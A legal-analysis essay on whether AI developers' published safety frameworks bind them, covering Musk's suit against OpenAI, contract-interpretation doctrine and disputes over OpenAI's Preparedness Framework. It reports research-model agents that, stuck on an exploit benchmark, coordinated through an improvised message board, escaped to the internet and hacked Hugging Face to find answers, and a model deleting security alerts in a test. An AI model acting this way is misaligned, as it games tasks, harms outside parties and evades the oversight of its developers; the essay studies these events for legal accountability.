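Two months later, she ruled that the emails were not an express contract, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) reported. She still let Musk pursue a claim based on a contract implied by OpenAI's conduct. In October, he chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead, a claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

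Discovery had also produced the personal notes of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, which Musk called a diary. In September 2017, Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the structure, and Brockman gave a similar assurance. In November, Brockman wrote in the notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if three months later they were turning it into a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social mission), "then it was a lie."

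Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in January 2026, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* published by FindLaw, but she relied on them for the fraud claim. In California, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it may commit fraud, so Musk had to prove what Brockman intended. She found that the notes could suggest an intent to deceive. She left for trial the separate question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

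The most useful line in the notes on that question is probably Brockman's prediction that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". It suggests that Brockman knew Musk had taken the assurances as a commitment, which matters under section 201. But Brockman wrote it almost two years after the founding, when Musk had already given most of the money, so it is weak evidence of what anyone promised in 2015. The line about being unable to say "we are committed" could mean that Brockman was hiding a plan or that he was deciding not to make a promise.

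A similar issue arises with a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and was also a defendant. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open project so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

That is decent evidence of how an informed outsider understood the donors' expectations. But Gonzalez Rogers used it in the January order to decide whether Microsoft might have known that OpenAI was breaching its duties. After the trial, one of Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that nobody had informed the company of any conditions on Musk's donations and that its own checks had found none.

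Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial to "streamline" the case. This removed the claims for which Brockman's private intentions mattered most. To win on breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that he had given the money for a specific purpose. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), the judge told jurors that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, while a gift to the hospital generally does not. Musk argued that his money was for safe, open-source AI, while OpenAI argued that it was general support.

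The jury never decided between them because, on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counted from when he knew or should have known that he had a case. Having found both claims late, the jurors had to skip the rest of the verdict form, as Chakraborty explained in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

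Musk said he would appeal. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) expected the appeal court to decide only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person would have realized that OpenAI had changed. That would still leave the meaning of the founding promise undecided.

One of the messages that hurt Musk most was his own public tweet from September 2020, in which he complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's lawyer returned to the tweet "again and again" as proof that Musk knew enough to sue years before he did. A customer who publicly accuses an AI developer of breaking its safety framework, then waits for better documents before suing, could face the same argument.

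## Past practice as evidence of what a commitment requires

A company's conduct can show what a contract means, even though its private notes often prove nothing, especially if the other side saw that conduct and didn't object. Suppose a café signs a one-year contract with a baker for bread "each morning". For three months, the baker arrives at seven and the café takes the bread without complaint. If the café then argues that "morning" meant five o'clock, a US court would give those three months of deliveries a lot of weight.

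### What counts as a course of performance

Lawyers call the baker's three months a course of performance. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that every US state has adopted at least in part, sets two conditions for one. The agreement must involve repeated occasions for one party to perform. The other party, knowing the nature of the performance and having an opportunity to object, must accept it or let it pass without objection.

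The Code's rules on sales mostly cover goods, and access to an AI model is usually a service. But section 202(4) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies nearly the same test to contracts in general, and gives "great weight" to conduct that meets it.

Even so, conduct doesn't override clear words. Section 203 of the Restatement ranks express terms first, then course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade. Course of dealing is how the same parties behaved under earlier contracts, such as last year's bread deliveries. Usage of trade is a practice so regular in a trade that people can expect it, as when every baker in the city delivers by seven.

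Waiver and modification concern departures from a contract rather than its meaning. If the contract requires bread by 6 a.m. and the café accepts it at seven for months, the café may have waived its right to cancel over the next late delivery, but it can usually insist on six again after giving fair notice. If the two sides agree to change the time to seven, they have modified the contract. Arguing waiver creates a problem for a company that also disputes the contract's meaning, because it implies that the contract did contain a stricter standard and that customers gave it up.

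Courts also use an older and looser idea called practical construction, under which the way people carried out a text before a dispute is evidence of its meaning. In *Old Colony Trust v. Omaha* (1913), the city of Omaha argued that an electric company's right to run wires in its streets covered electricity for lighting but not for power. The city had let the company supply both for years. The US Supreme Court sided with the company and wrote that such conduct has "great, if not controlling, influence".

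The California Supreme Court went further in *Crestview Cemetery v. Dieden* (1960), a dispute over a lawyer's fee. It reasoned that "actions speak louder than words" and was willing to follow the parties' conduct even if the judges would have read the words alone differently. A New York court would usually have to find the wording ambiguous first.

The conduct should come from before the dispute, because afterward each side has a reason to act for the record.

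### Whether a safety framework fits the test

OpenAI makes threshold determinations repeatedly, so it easily meets the requirement of repeated occasions. It is much harder to show that another party knew of the determinations and accepted them, because OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework alone and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) applies it in meetings that no customer attends. Six sets of consistent SAG minutes would give a plaintiff good evidence of a habit, but the decisions are not a course of performance if nobody outside the company knew about them.

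System cards partly solve this problem. Suppose a bank has a contract in which OpenAI promises to follow the framework, and the bank's risk department reads the card for every new model, so it knows how OpenAI rated each one and roughly why. The bank could complain or decline to renew, so if it keeps paying, its silence starts to look like acceptance. An ordinary subscriber's silence means much less, because someone with a $20 subscription may not have read the card and wouldn't be expected to complain about a capability rating.

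Silence is also weak evidence when a company does more than it promised. If the baker adds free croissants and the café doesn't object, that doesn't show that the contract includes croissants. Customers' silence is stronger evidence when they accept something that hurts them. The doctrine may therefore help OpenAI more than the people suing it. If the bank had read five system cards describing weak safeguards and said nothing, OpenAI could argue that both sides considered those safeguards sufficient.

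A plaintiff may do better by treating a system card as background to a later contract. A bank that signed in March 2026 could have read the February card, in which OpenAI explained how it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex. The card is a public statement, not a private intention, so the objective theory doesn't exclude it, and it shows how a reasonable customer would have understood the framework in March. A bank that signed in January can't use the card this way because it hadn't been published yet.

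The plaintiff could also use OpenAI's conduct as an admission. According to the official comment on section 202, the rule about course of performance doesn't cover a single occasion or the conduct of one party alone. Such conduct can still be evidence against that party, by showing that it knew or had reason to know what the other side meant. The comment gives self-serving conduct no weight. SAG decisions that no customer saw are therefore more useful against OpenAI than for it. (A routine practice is also admissible under Rule 406, but only to prove what the company did.)

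### How the companies have handled doubt

The best-documented practice is what a company does when it can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of security measures and safeguards against misuse. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models had reached the relevant threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the protections because it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold.

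Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. OpenAI's framework attaches its main duties to models that "reach" a threshold, so the company's practice matters more. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. It has since treated the GPT-5 models as High in biology too.

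OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity in February 2026. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched each skill to a test with a "canary" threshold, a score that serves as an early warning. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model wasn't consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

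In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be certain" the model "actually has these capabilities" but was treating it as High because it could not rule them out. OpenAI also described excelling on the tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be considered High, partly because the simulated network used for testing whole attacks had no active defenders, so beating it did not show that a model could beat a hardened target. OpenAI therefore accepted passing the tests as enough reason to treat a model as High, even though it did not establish that the model was High.

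The Astra announcements went through the same stages at the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". On August 18, it described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. It did not write "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" until September 1.

Some press reports were firmer than OpenAI about whether Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra "presented a 'Critical' cybersecurity risk". But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that Astra "may have reached" that level.

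The difference matters because Forlini also wrote that Astra "met" the threshold, in a paraphrase of remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at a press briefing. If Pachocki used that word, a senior OpenAI employee described Astra as Critical two weeks before the company officially did, and a lawyer should look for a recording. If the wording was the reporter's own, it is not evidence of OpenAI's position.

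On August 7, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". If OpenAI told Axios that the framework required this, the company would find it hard to argue later that it slowed down voluntarily. But OpenAI's own post that day didn't use the word "required". It used "Accordingly" to introduce the steps the company was taking.

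### What it means to "reach" a threshold

"Reach" could have at least three meanings in the framework. A model might reach a threshold when it has the capability, even if nobody has noticed. It might reach the threshold only when OpenAI decides that it has. Or it might reach the threshold once the evidence is serious enough that OpenAI can't rule out the capability.

OpenAI's practice fits the precautionary reading best. The company applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before establishing what they could do, and its compliance framework describes this approach as its practice. If a court adopted this reading, OpenAI would have to show that a worrying model was below the threshold before it could leave the safeguards off. A plaintiff would no longer have to prove what the model could do, which is very difficult for an outsider.

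Some evidence supports the reading in which the duty depends on OpenAI's decision. The company began monitoring every use of Astra with tools once it had "determined" that Astra might be Critical. But it had determined only that there was doubt. The two readings can therefore be combined, so that doubt is the standard and the company's finding of doubt starts the duty. This leaves a gap, because the duty would never start if OpenAI had good reason for doubt but made no finding.

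OpenAI's first objection would be that there are few instances. In cybersecurity, it has publicly used "cannot rule out" reasoning twice to move a model up to a new level, once for High and once for Critical. The biology decisions add to the pattern, but they concern a different risk and different tests. Omaha, by contrast, had let the electric company carry on for years.

The tests also keep changing. In Astra's system card, OpenAI said it had retired two of its evaluations for the High level because models had become too good at them, and had replaced them with four public benchmarks, two internal ones and long assessments supervised by experts. A passing score from February is therefore weak evidence of what a model had to do in August.

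The margin may have been thin even in February. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the test of finding exploits, so unless the passing mark changed, the earlier model passed that test too. On the consistency test, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the new model's three-point lead amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. If that test decided the classification, the result does not set a precise line between High and not High.

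This objection works against a plaintiff who wants to turn an old score into a fixed standard, but less well against one whose argument is about how OpenAI handled uncertainty. Although OpenAI changed its tests between February and August, it responded to uncertainty the same way both times.

The most serious objection is that courts shouldn't turn caution into a duty. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and a company should be able to take extra care once without promising to do so forever. If every precaution became a minimum standard, the SAG would have a reason to take fewer precautions, or at least to explain them less.

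OpenAI could have protected itself by stating that it was going beyond the framework. Instead, it wrote that it was treating the model as High "under our Preparedness Framework, activating the associated safeguards". That sounds more like a company applying its rules than one voluntarily exceeding them. On balance, the practice is decent evidence that "reach" covers cases of serious unresolved doubt, at least for customers who signed after reading about it. The practice alone is probably not enough to make OpenAI liable if it is less cautious next time.

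### The research model in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a harder case to classify in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified the main model in the attack on Hugging Face as Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on it were supposed to be solving ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden "flag". Many of them got stuck, left each other notes on an improvised message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers.

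According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller role.

On July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, several critics argued that the models appeared to meet the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying it "looks awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported that conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold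 worked.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating. It promised a technical report after a review by the company and outside advisers. In its August 26 account of the incident, it didn't give the research model a level under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's later statements imply that the research model was not Critical. On September 1, the company called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so an earlier model could have had the capability without being designated. Two days later, in its safety overview, OpenAI called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level", which, if literally true, means the research model never reached it. OpenAI did not explain why in either statement.

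The first of the two conditions for Critical is finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The agents exploited several unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in Artifactory, the software OpenAI used to supply its test machines with code packages. Whether those systems were "hardened" or "critical" is debatable. The agents also had help from login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

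Johnson himself raised a problem with the words "of all severity levels". He suggested that a model might have to show it could take control of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the computer. Astra later did this in a test, using a flaw it had discovered itself. During the July activity, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines through a kernel flaw, but that flaw was already public, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that the incident didn't demonstrate the first condition.

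The second condition, a new kind of attack on hardened targets with only a general goal to start from, seems to fit better. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target without being told to attack it, found a way in, and built a system for sending commands to the servers they had taken over.

OpenAI could reply that the framework rates a model, whereas this was the work of a large group. In its August account, the company wrote that the message board amplified the agents' abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". But when OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a browser and an operating system, they let it use up to 64 subagents, so the company evidently counts at least some teamwork as part of a model's capability. It could still distinguish a team it set up from agents that were supposed to be working separately.

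The Astra decision also shows how strictly OpenAI reads "hardened". Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges in one of the company's tests. OpenAI still rated it Critical, relying partly on its own experts' finding that Astra could break out of the official release of a widely used browser. The first success took 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12. OpenAI therefore can't easily argue that the research model fell short just because some hardened systems would have stopped it.

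The precautionary reading would make much of this argument unnecessary, because the question would be whether OpenAI could rule out Critical capability in late July. It couldn't do so for Astra based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It is hard to see how it could have done so for the research model, which had taken part in a real intrusion into another company, unless test results showed that the model was much weaker than Astra. OpenAI may have had such results, since it still rates GPT-5.6 Sol, which is of similar scale and took part in the same incident, only High.

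A plaintiff should therefore ask for any document in which OpenAI assessed the research model against the Critical threshold. A reasoned SAG decision that the model was below Critical would be strong evidence for the company if SAG made it before the critics spoke. If nobody assessed the model, the plaintiff could argue that OpenAI departed from its own practice.

OpenAI might have seen no need for a rating. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 and locked away the stored copies, so there would have been little left to halt after a finding of Critical. The dispute is mainly about the weeks before that. Agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory on June 26. The next day, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that they didn't need to stop it. Their response is evidence of how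 OpenAI handled a security alert, but it is evidence of what "reach" means only if someone involved was thinking about the framework.

OpenAI has also said that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, another unreleased model took part in the separate activity against OpenAI's own systems on July 19. That model came from the same family as Astra, but its later training was different. A lawyer would want to know whether what OpenAI learned from that model contributed to its doubts about Astra, and when those doubts began.

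The timing weakens the August decision as evidence for either side. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra 13 days after the critics' accusations appeared in the press. A court might suspect that the company was being unusually strict because people were watching. The court could not dismiss the February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex for that reason.

### Later conduct in other legal systems

English courts interpreting a contract would make much less use of this evidence. In *Schuler v. Wickman* (1973), a German manufacturer's sales agreement made it a "condition" that its British distributor visit six large car makers every week. The manufacturer ended the contract after the distributor missed some visits. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to use the parties' conduct after signing to decide what "condition" meant. It followed a 1970 decision in which Lord Reid warned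 that a contract might otherwise mean one thing when signed and another a year later.

Despite the English rule, parties can change their contract by agreement, and a court may hold them to a shared assumption if both have relied on it and it would be unfair to let one go back on it. An English judge may also consider conduct from before the contract as part of the background. The bank that signed in March 2026 could therefore point to OpenAI's February system card, but not to the Astra announcements in August.

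Canadian courts admit evidence of the parties' later conduct, but warily. In *Shewchuk v. Blackmont Capital* (2016), Ontario's Court of Appeal held that judges may use it only if the contract is still ambiguous after they have read the words in context. In an earlier case, *Canadian National Railways v. Canadian Pacific* (1978), a British Columbia court explained that such evidence is most persuasive when both parties acted deliberately and their acts fit only one reading, and much weaker when the parties are corporations and the acts are those of employees. SAG decisions are also the acts of employees, and they come from only one side, but a formal decision by senior staff should count for more than the habits of a sales team.

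New Zealand courts are more willing to consider how parties acted after making a contract. The Supreme Court accepted such conduct as an aid to interpretation in *Gibbons Holdings v. Wholesale Distributors* (2007). In *Bathurst Resources v. L&M Coal* (2021), it treated admissibility as a question of relevance, so the evidence must help show what the words would mean to a reasonable reader. A published system card could meet that test much more easily than minutes OpenAI kept private.

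The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of international contract rules that parties can choose to apply and that arbitrators sometimes use, make it even easier to use conduct as evidence. Article 4.3 lists the parties' conduct after making the contract among the circumstances relevant to interpretation, and it doesn't require the contract to be ambiguous first. The same list applies when interpreting one party's statements, which suits a policy that a single company wrote. A customer negotiating a contract that mentions a safety framework might therefore care about the choice of law as much as the wording of the promise.

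## When a company clarifies its own wording: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI explained that one line of its Preparedness Framework meant something narrower than readers might think. If the line meant what it appeared to mean, OpenAI had promised protections for the model that it apparently didn't have in place.

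### The disputed wording

The dispute is about the table row for High capability in cybersecurity. One column describes the harm a model with that capability could lead to, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI will require.

In the safeguards column, OpenAI promised "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a misaligned model while OpenAI's staff use it, for example by monitoring its actions or restricting its access to the internet. OpenAI didn't mention autonomy in that line.

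The risk column does mention autonomy. It describes two dangers. One is that criminals could carry out existing kinds of cyberattack on a much larger scale. The other is that a model could get around OpenAI's own monitoring and isolation, which would make every other risk harder to control. OpenAI introduced the second with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

Another table has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it. It is a "research category", meaning OpenAI studies it but has not set High and Critical thresholds for it. As a "potential response", OpenAI lists requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the main risk areas.

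So either OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model it uses widely inside the company, or it must have them only for those that also have long-range autonomy.

### The case for each reading

Critics of OpenAI take the broader view, and the rest of the safeguards column supports them. There, OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added a condition about autonomy but didn't. When OpenAI announced version 2, it also wrote that its thresholds "map to specific operational commitments", which suggests reaching High is enough to require the safeguards.

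An appendix on misalignment safeguards gives the critics a better argument. OpenAI lists five claims there and can meet the standard by establishing one or more of them. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which it would support with tests showing that the model can't act autonomously. This makes sense on the critics' reading, because a High cyber model would trigger the requirement and OpenAI could meet it by proving that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the claim would be almost useless, since the requirement would apply only to models that can act autonomously.

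OpenAI's reading makes more sense of the table's purpose. The heading of the safeguards column includes the term "risk-specific", and each of the two dangers has a matching safeguard, with misuse safeguards for criminals and misalignment safeguards for a model that escapes OpenAI's controls. OpenAI described the escape danger only for models with long-range autonomy. A model that loses track of what it is doing after an hour is unlikely to run a long secret campaign against its developer, so misalignment safeguards would have little to prevent. OpenAI could add that the appendix is explicitly illustrative, so a redundant entry there doesn't prove much.

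But the reason for a rule doesn't always limit when the rule applies. A swimming pool may require caps because long hair clogs the filters, and the rule may still cover bald swimmers. In the framework, "in conjunction with" introduces a description of what could go wrong, but OpenAI later used the same words as a condition on its duty.

The separate entry on long-range autonomy doesn't settle the dispute. Critics can argue that if autonomy already leads to a misalignment report for any High model, the cyber row must add safeguards that don't depend on autonomy. OpenAI can answer that the entry shows the company was thinking of High capability and autonomy as a pair. It can also say that a report is different from safeguards, so neither entry makes the other redundant.

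On the text alone, the critics' reading is better, mainly because of the appendix. The claim that the wording is unambiguous is harder to accept, given how two outsiders interpreted it in 2025, before there was a launch to defend or attack.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" triggered by High cyber capability, and added in a footnote that they might apply only with long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, listed the same safeguards for cybersecurity without that condition, and complained that OpenAI required them in only one risk area.

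Under the objective theory, what the words conveyed to readers like these two bloggers matters more than what OpenAI privately meant. Neither blogger treated OpenAI's present reading as the natural one. They are a small sample, and both were critical of OpenAI. But their criticism makes the footnote more useful to the company, because the critic who wrote it had no reason to invent a doubt in OpenAI's favor.

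### What OpenAI disclosed at launch

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that they are needed when that capability is combined with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

That explanation helps OpenAI only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the company had no good way to check. It acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for the capability and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of tasks carried out through the command line. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model scored 77.3% on that test, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Without a passing mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell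 what 77.3% shows about autonomy, but the 13-point rise is not reassuring.

Other results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's success in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. This shows some ability to get around monitoring, but not that the model would act against its developer, since it had been told to attack the network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

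OpenAI also disclosed that it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for about five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could miss the chance to stop harmful actions. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring gave some sign that the model was unlikely to be misaligned, but did not offer protection adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach in that statement. It could still have met the standard through another of the five claims, such as lack of autonomy, but that would have required the tests it didn't have.

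### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation on February 10. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

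After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling the wording ambiguous to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also investigated and, according to Mowshowitz, found the company's explanations unconvincing.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson added that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, based on the substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This makes the SAG's minutes central to OpenAI's defense.

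"Did not demonstrate" is a much easier standard to meet than the one OpenAI used for cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that level out. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have treated doubt about autonomy the same way, in which case even its own reading would have required the safeguards.

This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on who is right about the table. OpenAI's best answer is that it had set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so there was no level to rule out. But in April 2025 it had committed to working toward rigorous tests for its research categories, and ten months later it still had no robust test for this one. A court might be reluctant to let OpenAI benefit from that delay.

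The spokesperson didn't argue that OpenAI's internal use of the model was too small to count as "large-scale". That was probably sensible, since OpenAI had advertised that its engineers used early versions of the model to help build it.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, later presented the Midas Project's side of the dispute. She pointed out that OpenAI said in the system card's introduction that it was "activating" the associated safeguards, but did not mention the problem with them until page 29. She also noted that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

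The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, including whether one existed. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cited a POLITICO report that Bonta had opened an investigation into the July breach. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement under which an internal OpenAI committee reviews the safety and security of each model. Anything that committee wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex could show how OpenAI understood the safeguards at the time.

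The Hugging Face incident revived the argument. The Midas Project's founder told Nolan in July that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI can't answer that question with its February explanation if the model could work alone for days. It could argue instead that the model was in a test, which isn't a "large-scale internal deployment". In its August post, OpenAI did distinguish internal deployments, where it had focused its monitoring, from other training and testing, which it had monitored less completely.

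### The records that would decide it

If OpenAI's explanation is true, its files should look different from those of a company that found a missing safeguard shortly before a launch.

| Record | If OpenAI always meant High plus autonomy | If OpenAI originally meant High alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from before April 15, 2025 | An autonomy condition in an earlier version, or a comment that the risk column supplies one | A comment that all High cyber models will need misalignment safeguards, or an autonomy condition that the authors considered and dropped |
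| Safeguard plans from before the launch | A plan to test autonomy first and build misalignment safeguards only if necessary | Misalignment safeguards on the list of work to finish before the first High cyber launch |
| SAG minutes on GPT-5.3-Codex | A finding on autonomy, made before the group decided which safeguards the model needed | A discussion of missing safeguards, with autonomy raised later as a reason to go ahead |
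| Messages in which staff "recently realized" the problem | Surprise that anyone could read the line so broadly | Alarm that the line required something OpenAI hadn't built |

The safeguard plans are probably the most valuable of these. In the framework, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card from November 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". If it kept its promise, staff were by then deciding what safeguards a High cyber model would need, which required them to interpret the safeguards column.

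The drafts are more direct evidence of what the writers privately intended. They matter mostly because OpenAI publicly claimed to have had an "intended meaning". If the drafts showed that its staff had wanted safeguards for every High cyber model, that claim would be false, which could badly hurt the company in a deception case.

The drafts might also show that nobody thought about the question. One person may have written the risk column and another the safeguards column, without either noticing that the columns didn't match. In that case, OpenAI would have worked out its "intended meaning" only in 2026. Its explanation could still be a reasonable way to read the table, but it would lose any special weight as a report of what the drafters had in mind.

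The SAG minutes should be easier to interpret. On OpenAI's reading, autonomy determined whether the model needed a whole class of protections, so the group would presumably have examined it carefully before launch. If autonomy first appears in the minutes after someone noticed the ambiguity, it is hard to believe that the SAG had been using it as a test. Minutes that record a serious discussion in December, with the TerminalBench results attached, would strongly support OpenAI's reading.

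A lawyer should also ask for files on the models OpenAI has treated as High in biology since July 2025. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy covers High models in every main risk area, so staff already had a reason to assess autonomy in those models. If they did each time, that would support OpenAI's account of how it thinks about misalignment. If they never did, the sudden importance of autonomy in February would look suspicious. But these files can't establish what the cyber row means, because biology models have no equivalent line in their safeguards column.

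### Why the timing matters

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI asked in October 2025 whether a High cyber model would need misalignment safeguards, and a policy manager replied, "Only if it's autonomous too." OpenAI had no High cyber model at the time, so the manager had little reason to give a slanted answer. The reply would help rebut an accusation that OpenAI invented the autonomy condition for the GPT-5.3-Codex launch.

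The same reply on January 30, 2026, would be much weaker evidence. The release was a week away, and the other answer would have meant delaying it or launching in breach of the framework. The manager might have been honest, but people tend to find a reading more convincing when the alternative would cause them problems.

OpenAI published its reading before the press reported the Midas Project's accusation, so it can say it wasn't responding to critics. But it had an incentive to prefer the narrow reading once it realized that GPT-5.3-Codex might be High and that the safeguards weren't ready. A lawyer would want to know when that happened, and whether "recently realized" refers to a time before or after that.

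OpenAI's conduct after February has a similar weakness as evidence. In July, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had kept the model to "limited, monitored" use, and when the model behaved in unwanted ways, the company paused access and added safeguards. This extra care with a plainly autonomous model fits OpenAI's reading. But by then OpenAI had publicly committed itself to that reading, and it had good reasons to monitor such a model anyway.

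The February note is stronger evidence against customers who signed after OpenAI published it, since they would struggle to argue that they had understood the line more broadly. For earlier customers, it is only OpenAI's later opinion of what the line meant.

### How courts treat an agency's reading of its own rules

US courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because government agencies write regulations and later explain what they meant. Under *Auer* deference, a doctrine named after a 1997 case, a court may accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation even if the judge prefers another. The Supreme Court has limited the doctrine in ways that are relevant to late explanations.

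In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), sales representatives for a drug company claimed overtime pay. They promoted drugs to doctors but didn't sell to them. The Labor Department supported the representatives in court briefs, arguing that the overtime exemption for salespeople didn't cover them. The industry had treated such workers as exempt for decades, and the department had not objected.

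The Court refused to defer because the new reading would have imposed huge liability for conduct from before the department announced it. It also warned that deference encourages agencies to write vague rules and decide later what they mean.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a dispute over a Vietnam veteran's disability benefits, kept the doctrine but narrowed it. A judge must use all the ordinary methods of interpretation before calling a regulation ambiguous. Even then, the judge defers only if the agency's reading is reasonable, is its official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its "fair and considered judgment". Judges don't defer to a reading that the agency adopted because it was convenient in a lawsuit, or to one that unfairly surprises people.

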